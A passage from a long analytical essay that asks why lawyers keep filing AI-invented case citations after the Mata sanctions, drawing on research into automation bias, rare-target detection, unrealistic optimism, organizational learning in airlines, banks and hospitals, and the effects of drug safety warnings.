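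| Trusted a legal research product | 1 | A Louisiana lawyer said she had verified the cases with an AI-assisted Westlaw tool |
| Relied on someone else | 4 | A paralegal in Florida, a hired lawyer in Hawaii, a brief writer in Arizona and a law clerk in Texas |
| Ran out of time or lost focus | 3 | A three-day deadline in Indiana, an internet outage shortly before midnight in Michigan and a husband's death in New York |
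| An editing tool added text | 1 | A lawyer in Washington, DC, had put the brief through Grammarly and ProWritingAid |
| Filed the wrong draft | 1 | The Nebraska lawyer said he had uploaded a working draft |

Only four of the 13 mainly described a lack of knowledge about AI: the first three and the Louisiana lawyer, who said she had not realized that the Westlaw tool could produce fictitious authorities. The Washington lawyer admitted ignoring a warning from Lexis about its AI product. The Michigan lawyers said they normally checked AI output strictly.

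Other lawyers did not know anyone had used AI. In seven of 404 Media's 12 cases, someone other than the lawyer responsible for the filing had produced the draft or the citations. The Florida lawyer, who knew little about appeals, had taken one for free and paid a freelance paralegal to help. He did not realize her draft contained AI text. The widowed New York lawyer's clerk reported using Google, which now often puts an AI-written answer above the search results. Like LoDuca in *Mata*, these lawyers saw no special reason to distrust the draft.

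The Louisiana explanation points to another gap in what lawyers learned from the news. A lawyer who concluded from *Mata* that ChatGPT is unsafe might switch to a product made for lawyers and be less careful. Pfefferkorn cites a study by Stanford colleagues that found high levels of hallucination in AI research tools from Lexis, Westlaw and Practical Law, despite the industry's claims to have avoided or eliminated the problem. She thinks the companies share the blame when their marketing is more prominent than their disclaimers.

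### How far to believe the excuses

Lawyers' explanations to a judge are weak evidence of what happened. Courts punish bad faith more heavily than ignorance or accident, so lawyers have good reason to stress that they didn't know or made a mistake. None of the 13 said they had suspected a citation might be false and filed it anyway to save time, but at least one lawyer has probably done that.

Some of the excuses are hard to believe. The Nebraska lawyer, Greg Lake, denied using AI and said the computer holding his draft had later malfunctioned. The justices were not convinced and referred him for discipline. The Texas lawyer also described computer trouble and attached a $480 repair invoice that included work on his screen's background and brightness. Jim Calloway, a commentator on legal technology, warned on Legal Tech Monitor that judges are growing tired of such stories. The excuses reminded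 him of hearings on unpaid child support, where each parent had a different excuse and the judge had heard them all before.

*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) argues that ethics guidance has substantially weakened ignorance as a defense since 2024, when the American Bar Association and several states told lawyers to understand AI's limits before using it. But guidance only shows what lawyers should have known. Pfefferkorn concluded that in many of her 114 cases the lawyer had not understood that the tools could be wrong, although she worked largely from court orders, which often repeat the lawyer's own account.

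Most of these lawyers admitted that they had not properly checked the citations before filing, whatever else they blamed. These admissions are the most believable parts of their explanations because they hurt the lawyers who made them.

Some people who fail to check certainly know about the risk. Fortune (2025) mentions a case in which a judge struck testimony by a data scientist at Anthropic because it contained a hallucination from the company's own software. Like Rollo, the chair of his firm's AI subcommittee, the data scientist would have known without news coverage that language models can produce false information.

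### Trusting a tool that is usually right

Psychologists were studying misplaced trust in machines long before chatbots. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the research and distinguishes two overlapping problems. Complacency means watching an automated system less closely than its reliability warrants. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. It can lead to errors of commission, such as when a lawyer cites an invented case because a chatbot suggested it, and errors of omission, such as when a lawyer overlooks that a case has been overturned because the research tool gave no alert.

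According to the review, complacency appears when an automated task competes with other tasks for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not cure it. Automation bias also affects experts, and it occurs in teams as well as individuals. Training and instructions do not prevent it. If these findings hold for lawyers, an article or a course about *Mata* would leave much of the problem unsolved.

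The proposed cause is limited attention more than ignorance. Watching a system that is nearly always right seldom turns up a mistake, so people attend to something else, which is sensible most of the time. Charlotin made a similar point to Kaste, saying that AI is "just too good — but not perfect". Pfefferkorn describes lawyers in small offices with heavy caseloads, unreliable support staff and problems at home. These pressures lead to mistakes, and AI, which is supposed to relieve them, adds a new way to make mistakes.

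Much of the research concerned people who supervise a machine in real time, such as pilots. A lawyer usually has hours or days to look up a case and can do it without handling other tasks at the same time. The instruction can also be more definite, such as "open every case before you sign" instead of "stay alert". So the finding that instructions don't work may be too pessimistic for law.

Restrepo and colleagues add that a tool's accurate output can make its next error more dangerous. Their very simple mathematical model of how a chatbot writes a brief uses short lists of numbers to represent four kinds of content, which are facts, correct law, falsehoods, and the unsettled legal question in the lawyer's request. At each step, the model adds the kind that best matches a weighted average of everything so far. Given a request resembling Schwartz's, it produced two statements of fact, six pieces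 of correct law, and then a fabrication. A lawyer who spot-checked the first few paragraphs would have found them accurate and might have stopped there.

This is a toy model, and its creators chose the numbers, so it doesn't show that real chatbots follow this pattern. They also didn't test how lawyers react. But their practical point doesn't depend on the physics. They argue that a chatbot is most likely to fail on unsettled questions with few precedents, which are also the questions lawyers most want help with. A lawyer who has tried the tool on familiar law may therefore overestimate how well it handles harder questions.

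### When errors are rare

People also tend to miss things that seldom appear. In 2005 the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to report whether cluttered displays, somewhat like airport baggage scans, contained a target. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays had one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, a 2007 paper by Fleck and Mitroff, reports these figures and a similar result from its own experiment, in which people looked for a tool among toys, clothes, birds and food. They missed 10% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 19% when a tenth did and 31% when only 2% did.

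Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People could tell rare targets apart from other objects about as well as common ones, but they needed more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare. This shift was very large, at 1.8 standard deviations. The true figure may be smaller, because small studies reported the biggest shifts, which can happen when journals mostly publish striking results. According to a leading theory, people also stop searching sooner when targets are rare.

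Even professionals miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added a set of mammograms to radiologists' ordinary work, where cancer is rare, and also showed them the same images in a test where it was common. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work and 12% in the test, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Very rare targets may be even harder to find. In a mobile game about airport security, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

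False citations have moved into this range as chatbots have improved. Liu and colleagues found a 25% error rate for GPT-3.5, at which a lawyer would see about three genuine citations for every false one. The best later version had an error rate of 1.23%, at which the lawyer would see about 80 genuine citations for every false one.

Reviewers miss a larger share of a better model's errors, but fewer errors in total. Suppose they miss false citations at about the rates in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment. Of 1,000 citations from the older model, 250 are false, and reviewers miss perhaps 15% of those, or 38. Of 1,000 from the better model, about 12 are false, and reviewers miss 31% of those, or 4. The number of false citations falls about twentyfold, while the number that reviewers miss falls about tenfold. The low-prevalence effect therefore cancels some of the improvement, but it can't by itself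 explain why more bad filings reach the courts.

More false citations could get through if a better tool leads lawyers to stop checking altogether. Lawyers who looked up every citation from the older model and missed only 2% of the false ones would let 5 through. If they trusted the better model and looked up nothing, all 12 of its false citations would get through.

The comparison with baggage screening also has limits. A screener can look at a bag and miss the knife, but a lawyer who looks up an invented citation in Westlaw will find no such case, or a different one, and can hardly overlook that. The effect applies more directly to a lawyer who reads a brief hoping that a bad citation will stand out, as the local lawyer in *Lexos* apparently did. It may also apply to someone checking dozens of quotations against their sources, who could easily miss the one that is slightly wrong.

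Fleck and Mitroff let half of their volunteers press a key to take back their previous answer. These volunteers missed only 10% of the rarest tools, compared with 31% in the other group. Many of the misses had been hasty key presses by people who realized a moment later that they had seen the tool. Fleck and Mitroff therefore doubted that rarity explains errors in radiology, where readers spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image. But the later mammogram results suggest that rarity does play a part. Lawyers have more time than the volunteers or radiologists and can correct a draft until they file it, so this kind of haste should matter less to them, except perhaps just before a deadline.

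### What warnings and experience change

A news story about a fined lawyer serves as a warning to others. Fleck and Mitroff warned all their volunteers that the tools they were searching for would generally be very rare, and urged them to resist an automatic "nothing there" response. Volunteers who could not correct their answers still missed nearly a third of the rarest tools. The experiment had no unwarned group, so the warning may have helped a little, but it didn't solve the problem. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* explains that people have little voluntary control over this tendency to miss rare items, and that reminding themselves of the search's importance won't be enough.

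Most other remedies have not worked well either. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including pairing up searchers and forcing them to answer more slowly, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The only one that helped people find rare targets was to interrupt the search with short bursts in which targets were common and tell people after each answer whether they were right. This also produced more false alarms. A false alarm would do less harm in a law office, where it would only mean looking up a real case twice, than in a hospital, where it can frighten a patient and lead to further tests.

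Experience can make people more or less careful, depending on what it teaches them. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift toward "nothing there" was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. A conscientious lawyer who opens case after case and finds each one in order gets the same feedback, so people who do check may gradually lose the habit.

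Feedback about people's own misses reverses the usual pattern. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment by Kunar and colleagues in which people searched mammograms and received exaggerated reports of how many cancers they had missed. They became too ready to report cancer. Lawyers rarely get such feedback, because a lawyer who files a fabricated citation learns nothing from it unless an opponent or a judge notices. A story about somebody else's fabricated citation is a much weaker signal than feedback about one's own.

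People may also stop thinking about a warning partway through a task. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 60 members of the public searched for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time. It attributes most misses of the rare targets to wandering attention. If something similar happens to someone reviewing a brief, they may know that AI invents cases but not be thinking about it by page 20.

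These experiments used pictures, and many tested ordinary volunteers, although Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professional searchers. A closer test would tell a random half of a group of lawyers about *Mata*, give all of them a series of AI-written briefs with a few planted fabrications, and record which of the cited cases each lawyer opened. It would have to run for weeks, because lawyers might heed the warning on the first brief and forget it by the tenth.

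### "It happens to careless lawyers"

A lawyer can also know that AI invents cases and that other lawyers have been caught, and still not feel personally at risk. Psychologists call this unrealistic optimism. In a 1980 study, Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students how their chances of experiencing 42 events compared with their classmates' chances. On average, they thought they were more likely than their classmates to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones, which could not be true of the group as a whole.

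News coverage of AI errors makes this kind of optimism easy. Schwartz vouched for cases that couldn't be found, and a reader who would never do that may feel safe. The incidents 404 Media collected involve vertigo, malware and a frustrated lawyer who still uses a dictation phone. The typical offender Pfefferkorn describes is a lawyer in a solo or small practice who used ChatGPT for a plaintiff, which might reassure a defense lawyer at a large firm with an expensive research tool.

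Lawyers may find their colleagues' experience just as reassuring. The Hawaii lawyer told 404 Media that nearly all lawyers use AI to some degree and that it becomes a problem only when they get caught. The lawyer also said that other local attorneys had been sanctioned in cases that were public but almost impossible to find without knowing what to search for. If that is typical, lawyers see many colleagues use AI without trouble and hear about few of the failures.

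No lawyer in these cases is known to have said "that only happens to careless people", and for some lawyers the belief would be true, because a lawyer who opens every cited case faces less risk than one who doesn't. The belief is unrealistic when most members of a group claim to be safer than the rest. A survey could easily test for this by asking lawyers to compare their own chance of filing a fabricated citation with their colleagues'.

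Weinstein also found that students' optimism shrank, though it didn't disappear, when they read other students' reasons for expecting a good future. They had apparently not considered that others had advantages too. By the same logic, the near miss of Topaz, who had checked his references, might worry a careful lawyer more than the story of Schwartz.

### A simple duty

Many lawyers would say none of this psychology is needed to explain the failure to check. Carla Wale, who directs the law library at the University of Washington, told Kaste she was surprised that people still make this mistake after so much news coverage. To her, the basic rule is simply that lawyers have to read the cases they cite, whatever tool suggested them. On this view, a lawyer who files an invented case has skipped a known and easy step, as careless lawyers did before AI.

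Fortune made a related argument in June 2025, calling the court cases outliers among lawyers who use AI. If most of these lawyers check the AI's output, a weakness that everyone shares can't be the whole explanation. But the known cases understate how many lawyers don't check. If a draft has a 17% chance of containing an invented citation, the figure used earlier, about five out of six unchecked drafts would contain none, and nobody would find out that the lawyer had skipped the check.

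The two views make some different predictions. If these failures are ordinary breaches of duty, the offenders should be people who cut corners in other ways, often more than once, and most of them should never have tried to verify anything. If attention is the main problem, careful people with clean records should fail too, especially when they are busy, and their checks should get worse after a long run of good citations. A decline in checking as the tools improve would not show which view is right, because both predict it. A lawyer who weighs the effort of checking against the expected penalty would also check less when errors are rarer.

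The recorded cases give some support to each view. The five repeat offenders in Pfefferkorn's sample account for about a tenth of its cases. The United States has more than a million lawyers, so if the errors were random, almost nobody would appear twice. But those five may also use AI more than others do, and one discovery may have led judges and opponents to look harder at their other filings. Most of the lawyers in 404 Media's collection also seem never to have opened the cases they cited, as the simpler view predicts.

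That view is harder to apply to people who did make some effort. Sullivan & Cromwell had a separate citation review, and Topaz checked his references before the chatbot added another. The Louisiana lawyer, if her account is true, tried to verify her cases but picked the wrong tool. Another warning that AI invents sources would probably have changed little, because these people already knew about the problem or believed they had dealt with it.

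## When do organizations learn from the failures of others?

Every lawyer at a firm can know about *Mata* while the firm goes on producing briefs the same way. Organizational learning is a lasting change in an organization's routines, the regular ways its people work. Vicarious learning is such a change that follows someone else's failure. Several studies have found signs of it in banks, airlines and hospitals, but most of the learning they found came from failures inside an organization or close to it. *Mata* was a distant event for nearly every firm, which may explain why the record in law seems different.

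### Fixing an error or changing the rule

The organizational theorist Chris Argyris compared most learning in organizations to a thermostat, which switches the heat on and off to keep a room at 68 degrees but doesn't change the setting. Argyris called this single-loop learning in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (1977). In double-loop learning, people also ask whether 68 degrees is the right setting. In *Teaching smart people how to learn* (1991), Argyris argued that highly skilled professionals are often very good at single-loop learning and bad at double-loop learning, partly because they have spent their lives mastering and applying a discipline.

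A lawyer who replaces a fabricated citation with a real one has corrected an error, but if the firm's unwritten rule is that a brief is ready once a partner likes the draft, the firm can file another bad brief next month. The firm would change the rule by deciding that a brief is ready only when somebody has opened every cited source. Correcting errors alone can achieve little. The *Leiske* correction and Wingate's replacement order both still contained false law. Adding a warning about AI to the office manual falls between correcting an error and changing the unwritten rule, because it changes a written rule but may not change what anyone does before filing.

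### Rockets, airlines and banks

Madsen and Desai's *Failing to learn?* (2010) compared how past successes and failures affected the later performance of organizations that launched rockets into orbit between 1957 and 2004. It found that organizations learned more from failures, and that this knowledge faded more slowly than knowledge from successes. Those that failed spectacularly often did better in the long run, according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). But unlike rocket failures, which are hard to hide, a fabricated citation may never be discovered.

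Researchers can study airlines more closely because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents, publishes its findings. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) examined whether airlines learn more when the causes of accidents and incidents vary or when they are similar. It covered the 1,346 accidents and incidents that 310 US airlines had between 1983 and 1997, and sorted the causes into 23 categories.

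They measured variety with the index *H* = −Σ *P*ᵢ ln *P*ᵢ, where *P*ᵢ is the share of causes that fall into category *i*. An accident with a single cause scores 0, and the score rises as the causes spread over more categories. In a 1995 Delta accident, turbulence badly injured a flight attendant who had not sat down, which counts as one cause. A 1997 Southwest accident had six:

- Birds flew into an engine.
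- The pilot aborted the takeoff improperly.
- A flight attendant ordered an evacuation without telling the captain.
- The attendant did not talk to the other attendants either.
- Nor did the attendant find out where the suspected fire was.
- The airline had not given all crew members joint training.

If the attendant's three errors form one category and each other cause has its own, the Southwest accident scores about 1.24.

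Airlines whose recent accidents and incidents had more varied causes later had fewer accidents and incidents. An increase of one standard deviation (0.23) in the index of how varied the causes were was associated with 0.88 fewer events per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of 4.07. These airlines also had fewer pilot errors. Haunschild and Sullivan think varied causes make it harder to blame the pilot and stop there. One airline executive told them about two accidents that had looked unrelated. In one, a pilot had taken off without de-icing the plane. In the other, a maintenance crew had forgotten to put covers back on the engines. Closer inspection showed that both the pilot and the crew had been hurrying because the airline put so much emphasis on leaving on time.

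These findings all concern learning from an airline's own accidents. Haunschild and Sullivan measured other airlines' experience by the total number of miles the industry had flown. As that total grew, accident rates fell at airlines with many types of aircraft but not at airlines with few. The airlines with mixed fleets may have had better access to industry information, staff to analyze it and more pressure from regulators. But the total rises every year as technology improves and rules get stricter, so safer planes may explain some of the apparent learning.

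*Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others* (Kim and Miner, 2007) provides the most direct evidence about competitors. It examined whether US commercial banks were more likely to survive after other banks and thrifts (savings institutions) had failed or nearly failed, and found that banks learned from these events, especially local ones. A bank may do better after a neighbor fails because it picks up the neighbor's customers rather than because it learned something, but that explanation works less well for near-failures, since a bank that recovers is still there to compete.

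### Surgeons and their colleagues

KC, Staats and Gino (2013), in *Learning from My Success and from Others’ Failure*, separated people's own experience from their colleagues'. They followed 71 heart surgeons in Massachusetts through 6,516 bypass operations between 1999 and 2009. All the operations used a new technique in which the surgeon works on a beating heart instead of stopping it. An operation counted as a failure if the patient died in the hospital afterward, which about 3% did. (Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation found misconduct in four other papers. Gino denies wrongdoing.)

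If *p* is the chance that the next patient dies, the main regression is:

*ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₁ × own successes + β₂ × own failures + β₃ × colleagues' successes + β₄ × colleagues' failures + other factors*

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of death. Colleagues are other heart surgeons at the same hospital. The other factors include the patient's age and illnesses, the date, the hospital and the surgeon. A negative coefficient means more of that kind of experience was associated with fewer deaths.

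| Past experience | Coefficient | Change in the odds of death for each additional case |
|---|---|---|
| Own successes (β₁) | −0.00727 | 0.7% lower |
| Own failures (β₂) | 0.1709 | 19% higher |
| Colleagues' successes (β₃) | −0.00019 | Almost none |
| Colleagues' failures (β₄) | −0.0354 | 3.5% lower |

Surgeons thus seemed to improve after their colleagues' failures but get worse after their own. After ten deaths among colleagues' patients, a patient's 3% risk of death would fall to about 2.1%. This estimate is uncertain, however. It is statistically significant at the 10% level but not the usual 5% level, and the data are compatible with anything from a 7% reduction per colleague's failure to no effect.

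KC and colleagues explain the pattern with attribution theory, which holds that people tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on those people. A surgeon who thinks their own patient died through bad luck has no reason to change anything, but may see a colleague's failure as an avoidable mistake and try not to repeat it. KC and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, and surgeons might do worse after a failure for other reasons, such as changes in their team. The researchers found no sign that surgeons with more past failures were getting riskier patients.

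They also counted the successes and failures of surgeons at other hospitals, and found that these had no significant effect on a surgeon's own results. They ran this test to rule out other explanations, such as a general improvement in technology. But it may be their most relevant result for *Mata*, because a fine for a firm in another city is more like a death at another hospital than a death at the surgeon's own.

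### Why law may not be an exception

Only two of the four studies offer good evidence that organizations or professionals learn from failures elsewhere, and in both cases those failures were nearby. The findings therefore conflict less with the legal profession's experience than they seem to, because few law firms have had a nearby failure to learn from. The 12 largest airlines in Haunschild and Sullivan's data had 531 accidents and incidents in 15 years, or about three a year each. By contrast, the 587 US lawyer entries that Vaquill counted amount to roughly one for every 290 law firms, based on the Census Bureau's 2005 count of firms.

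Learning can also be slow. Haunschild and Sullivan reproduce figures showing that American Airlines' accident rate fell from 24.8 per million departures in the late 1950s to 3.8 in the early 1980s. That improvement took about 25 years and was partly due to better aircraft. *Mata* is only three and a half years old. Law firms may also have learned more than the count of cases suggests, because the count, unlike the airline figures, is not a rate.

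### How lessons get lost

Nurses deal with small failures all day, and hospitals learn little from them. Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, analyzed 239 hours of observation of 26 nurses at nine hospitals, most of which were chosen for excellent nursing. Most of the 194 failures recorded were obstacles such as missing supplies or information, and the rest were errors. For 93% of the obstacles, the nurses did what was needed to continue the patient's care and told nobody who could fix the cause. One nurse who ran out of clean linen took some from another unit, which may have left that unit short.

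Tucker and Edmondson found that nurses drew attention to the underlying problem in only 7% of their responses, even counting times when they only mentioned it to the person responsible. According to ISMP's *Turn Short-Term Fixes Into Long-Term Remedies*, just one incident in this line of research led to a change in the system. The nurses were busy, and seven of the nine who discussed working around obstacles found it gratifying. Tucker told the Harvard Gazette (2002) that the hospitals had "no organizational mechanism to learn from these individual failures".

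An associate who finds an invented case in a colleague's draft can behave like the nurse with the linen. Deleting the case takes a minute and saves the colleague embarrassment, but nobody else at the firm finds out that it got that far. The hypothetical firm described earlier, whose reviewers fix about 166 bad drafts a year, could fix them all without using any of them to improve its routine.

People can also hear about a failure and decide that it doesn't apply to them. Safety researchers Richard Cook and David Woods call this "distancing through differencing". Reviewers focus on the differences, real or imagined, between their own workplace and the one where the failure happened. Cook and Woods give the example of a chemical fire that broke out during maintenance at a large high-technology factory. Safety systems detected the fire and put it out. The company was effective by almost any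 standard, yet its managers, safety officers and workers all took a narrow view of what the incident meant for them.

A large firm could dismiss *Mata* by listing the ways it differs from Levidow, Levidow & Oberman. Schwartz had limited access to federal cases, mistook ChatGPT for a search engine and stood by the results when challenged. Even if none of this applies to the large firm, its lawyers could still file a brief without opening the cases it cites. This is only a plausible explanation, because no firm is on record as having dismissed *Mata* in this way.

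It also fits poorly with KC and colleagues' theory that blaming a failure on the person who made it helps others learn, because they can avoid doing the same. Cook and Woods's work suggests the opposite, because people who blame someone unlike themselves feel safe. Perhaps the effect of blame depends on how similar observers think they are to the person who failed. Surgeons know that colleagues in the same hospital have similar training, patients and equipment, so they can't easily blame a colleague's failure on a difference between them. Lawyers reading about Schwartz can easily decide that he is a different sort of person.

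Even when an organization does change, the change may not last. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, studied drug companies between 1997 and 2004. Of the 146 companies, 48 had a serious error, such as a drug that they had to withdraw for safety reasons, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*. Afterward these companies applied for fewer patents, tested drugs more and published more articles connected to new trials. Over time the effect wore off. (Some of the extra testing may also have been a response to regulators' demands.)

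Staff turnover, new executives and investors' impatience can all weaken the focus on safety. Success can too, because the danger seems to have passed after a few years without an accident. In Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?*, Polidoro adds that the media and the public move on. In law, the public reminders continue because courts keep finding new cases. But a firm that tightened its checks in 2023 and has found nothing since may still wonder whether they are worth the effort. This loss of focus would not explain why a firm never changed its routine after *Mata*.

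### Accident reports and sanctions orders

Lawyers learn about AI failures mostly from sanctions orders and news stories about those orders. A judge considering sanctions has to decide whether particular people broke a rule and what penalty they deserve. The airline industry, by contrast, has accident reports from the NTSB, which tries to establish what caused an accident and recommends changes to airlines, manufacturers and regulators, but does not decide who is legally liable.

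| | NTSB report on the Southwest accident | Sanctions order in *Mata* |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | What caused the accident? | Did the lawyers act in bad faith? |
| Main findings | Six causes, including a gap in the airline's training | Misconduct by two lawyers, for which their firm shared responsibility |
| Intended use | Preventing similar accidents | Deterring these lawyers and others like them |

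An accident report on *Mata* might also have listed several causes: the firm's limited research service, Schwartz's lack of admission to the federal court, LoDuca's failure to open the cases, ChatGPT's false output, and the apparent lack of any procedure for responding when an opponent says cited cases don't exist.

Castel's order mentions most of these facts, but mainly to judge how the two lawyers had behaved. Most of the public heard an even simpler version, in which a lawyer used ChatGPT and didn't check its output. That version has one cause, so it scores 0 on Haunschild and Sullivan's index. The five causes above would score about 1.6 if each had its own category. Varied experience seems to have helped airlines, but they were learning from their own accidents, so we don't know whether fuller accounts of another firm's failure would help law firms.

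Major accident investigations also dig deeper than a judge normally can. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, a special commission reviewed 30,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews within months, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Judge Castel worked from court filings, sworn statements and a hearing. A $5,000 fine wouldn't justify an investigation on the shuttle commission's scale, but someone could investigate 20 such cases together and go beyond the court orders that Pfefferkorn mostly relied on.

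Blame can also make it harder to find out what happened, as the lawyers' excuses collected by 404 Media suggest. KC and colleagues likewise say that surgeons who fear a lawsuit may focus on explaining a death away. Morris and Moore, cited by Haunschild and Sullivan, found that private pilots learned more from accidents than commercial pilots did, and attributed the difference to commercial pilots' accountability to their supervisors.

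Other dangerous industries also try to separate finding causes from assigning blame. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre makes this distinction in its handbook on chemical accidents. Several countries have set up boards to investigate major industrial disasters, according to *Learning lessons from chemical incidents*.

Courts still sometimes need to assign blame. A no-fault inquiry would suit LoDuca's failure to open the cases better than his false story about a vacation, because a court cannot work if lawyers lie to it. In aviation, regulators can suspend a pilot's license and victims can sue, while the NTSB runs a separate no-fault investigation. Two judges, Wilner in *Lacey* and Will in *Leiske*, came close to an accident investigation when they tried to trace how the false material had got into a brief. But each had authority only over the case at hand and could not tell other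 firms to change their procedures.

### Other conditions that might matter

Airlines are few and closely connected, so each can follow nearly every serious accident in the industry. Haunschild and Sullivan's data included 310 airlines, while there are more than 168,000 law firms. A lawyer working alone in Nebraska has no safety department to read sanctions orders from Georgia. If the results for banks carry over, such a lawyer would learn more from a colleague's fine at the local courthouse. Even local cases are not reliable lessons, since the *Shahid* ruling did not prevent the false order in *Payne*, in the same state.

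When organizations share equipment, a fix can reach all of them, even those that haven't learned from the failure. If a type of plane has a faulty part, the manufacturer can redesign the part for every airline. Lawyers also share equipment, such as chatbots, Westlaw and Lexis, and better models have already cut the rate of invented citations at firms that changed nothing. But improvements don't always spread, even between organizations that are closely connected by their equipment. Only British Airways and Air France flew the Concorde. Haunschild and Sullivan report that after an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators discovered that British Airways had recommended changes to the plane's water deflector in 1995 and that Air France had not made them.

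An industry can learn far more from reports of near misses and disasters than from disasters alone. The NTSB records incidents that could have affected safety as well as accidents that caused harm, and Kim and Miner found that banks learned from near-failures. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) describes nuclear power programs that make regular self-assessment part of correcting problems. Law firms have nothing similar industry-wide. A firm that caught an invented case before filing would gain little by announcing it, and might worry its clients and insurer. Firms could pool such reports anonymously, without the client's name or the facts of the case.

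Somebody also needs the authority to change the routine. An airline's managers can order every crew to follow a new checklist, and regulators can order every airline to adopt it. At a large law firm, a managing partner may hesitate to impose a checklist on senior partners who bring in the clients. Yet authority alone can't be enough, because lawyers in solo practice can change their routines whenever they like, and they made up half of Pfefferkorn's sample.

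Closeness has the best statistical support of these conditions, since it mattered for both banks and surgeons. Varied causes also have good support, but only for an airline's own accidents. Support for near-miss reports comes mainly from the banks and from common practice in dangerous industries. None of the four studies tested authority or no-blame investigations separately.

### From airlines to law firms

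These studies are all observational, because researchers cannot assign accidents to airlines at random. Airlines with varied accidents may differ from others in ways that Haunschild and Sullivan could not measure, although they controlled for size, age, profits and other factors, and got similar results when they compared each airline only with itself over time. The four statistical studies also measured results rather than routines, so a fall in accidents may reflect a change in procedure, but the researchers did not observe one. Tucker and Edmondson did observe people at work, but they observed only 26 nurses.

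Two differences between law and aviation suggest that law firms would learn less from one another's failures than airlines do, though nobody has measured this. A pilot who makes a mistake may die, while a lawyer who files a fabricated citation often goes unpunished. Planes are also subject to detailed federal rules, whereas briefs are left mostly to the judgment of whoever signs them.

Researchers could use Charlotin's database for a rough test. They could pick courts where a judge had sanctioned a local lawyer over AI, and compare later filings there with filings in similar courts that had not yet had a case. If lawyers learn from nearby failures as banks seem to, invented citations should become rarer in the first group. The researchers would have to check random samples of briefs from both groups instead of counting the cases that judges detect.

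## Which responses to publicized errors changed routines in medicine?

Hospitals and health authorities routinely count deaths, infections and prescriptions, so researchers can check what happened after a warning, a new rule or a change in equipment. Nobody has comparable figures for legal briefs. In medicine, warnings often changed little. Safer equipment looks more promising, but it took decades to reach most hospitals.

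### Drug safety warnings

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns about drug risks through letters to doctors, public advisories and boxed warnings on labels. In 2012 Stacie Dusetzina of Harvard Medical School and her colleagues reviewed 49 studies of how these warnings affected prescribing and patient care. The warnings' impact was "varied and unpredictable", according to UChicago Medicine's *Study* (2012), a summary from the review director's university.

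Warnings about a serious side effect worked best. After the FDA linked the diabetes drug rosiglitazone to heart problems, patients switched to other diabetes drugs. But a warning that one type of asthma drug should be taken with a second, controlling medicine had little effect. Few patients took the second medicine before the warning, and the share did not rise significantly afterward. Doctors also did not test glucose more often in patients taking antipsychotics after the FDA advised monitoring them for diabetes.

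Some warnings worked slowly or had unintended effects. The FDA first warned doctors in February 1995 not to combine cisapride with certain other drugs, but prescribing changed substantially only after a third alert in June 1998. Warnings about antidepressants for children and adolescents also reduced antidepressant use among adults. One study suggested that suicides among young people rose because more of them had untreated depression.

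Dusetzina and her colleagues found that the most effective warnings were simple, specific and repeated, and applied to drugs that had alternatives. A Scottish study, *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing*, compared warnings from 2004 and 2009 about giving antipsychotics to people with dementia. It found much stronger evidence that the first warning reduced prescribing than that the second did, and linked the difference to how regulators had designed and distributed them. News stories about *Mata* and later cases have been repetitive, but "be careful with AI" is much less specific than "stop prescribing this drug".

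Some apparent successes may not be real. *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England* points out that many studies compare drug use before and after a warning without allowing for existing trends. If prescriptions were already falling by 5% a year, a warning would seem to have worked even if every doctor ignored it. Studies that allow for trends tend to find smaller or more mixed effects.

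One such study comes from the Spanish region of Valencia, where officials wanted doctors to stop prescribing fast-acting fentanyl, a powerful opioid, for pain not caused by cancer. *Impact of Three Safety Interventions Targeting Off-Label Use of Immediate-Release Fentanyl* found that these prescriptions fell steadily while doctors had to complete extra steps to write them, and began to rise again soon after that requirement ended. The extra steps seem to have changed what doctors prescribed but not what they preferred to prescribe. A national safety warning had no visible benefit.

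### Forty years of vincristine deaths

Vincristine is a cancer drug for injection into a vein. Injecting it into the fluid around the spinal cord instead destroys nerve tissue and nearly always kills the patient. Some leukemia patients need vincristine in a vein and another drug, such as methotrexate, in the spine. When both arrive in syringes, a doctor can pick up the wrong one. The standard connector, called a Luer, fits both vein lines and spinal needles, so it doesn't prevent the mistake.

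The first known victim of a mistaken spinal injection of the cancer drug vincristine died in 1968. In *The quest to eliminate intrathecal vincristine errors*, Noble and Donaldson (2010) counted 58 known cases by 2007 and described how accidents continued after the warnings.

| Year | Warning or rule | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | A report on a boy's death in the US recommends safer practice | Another death reported in 1980 |
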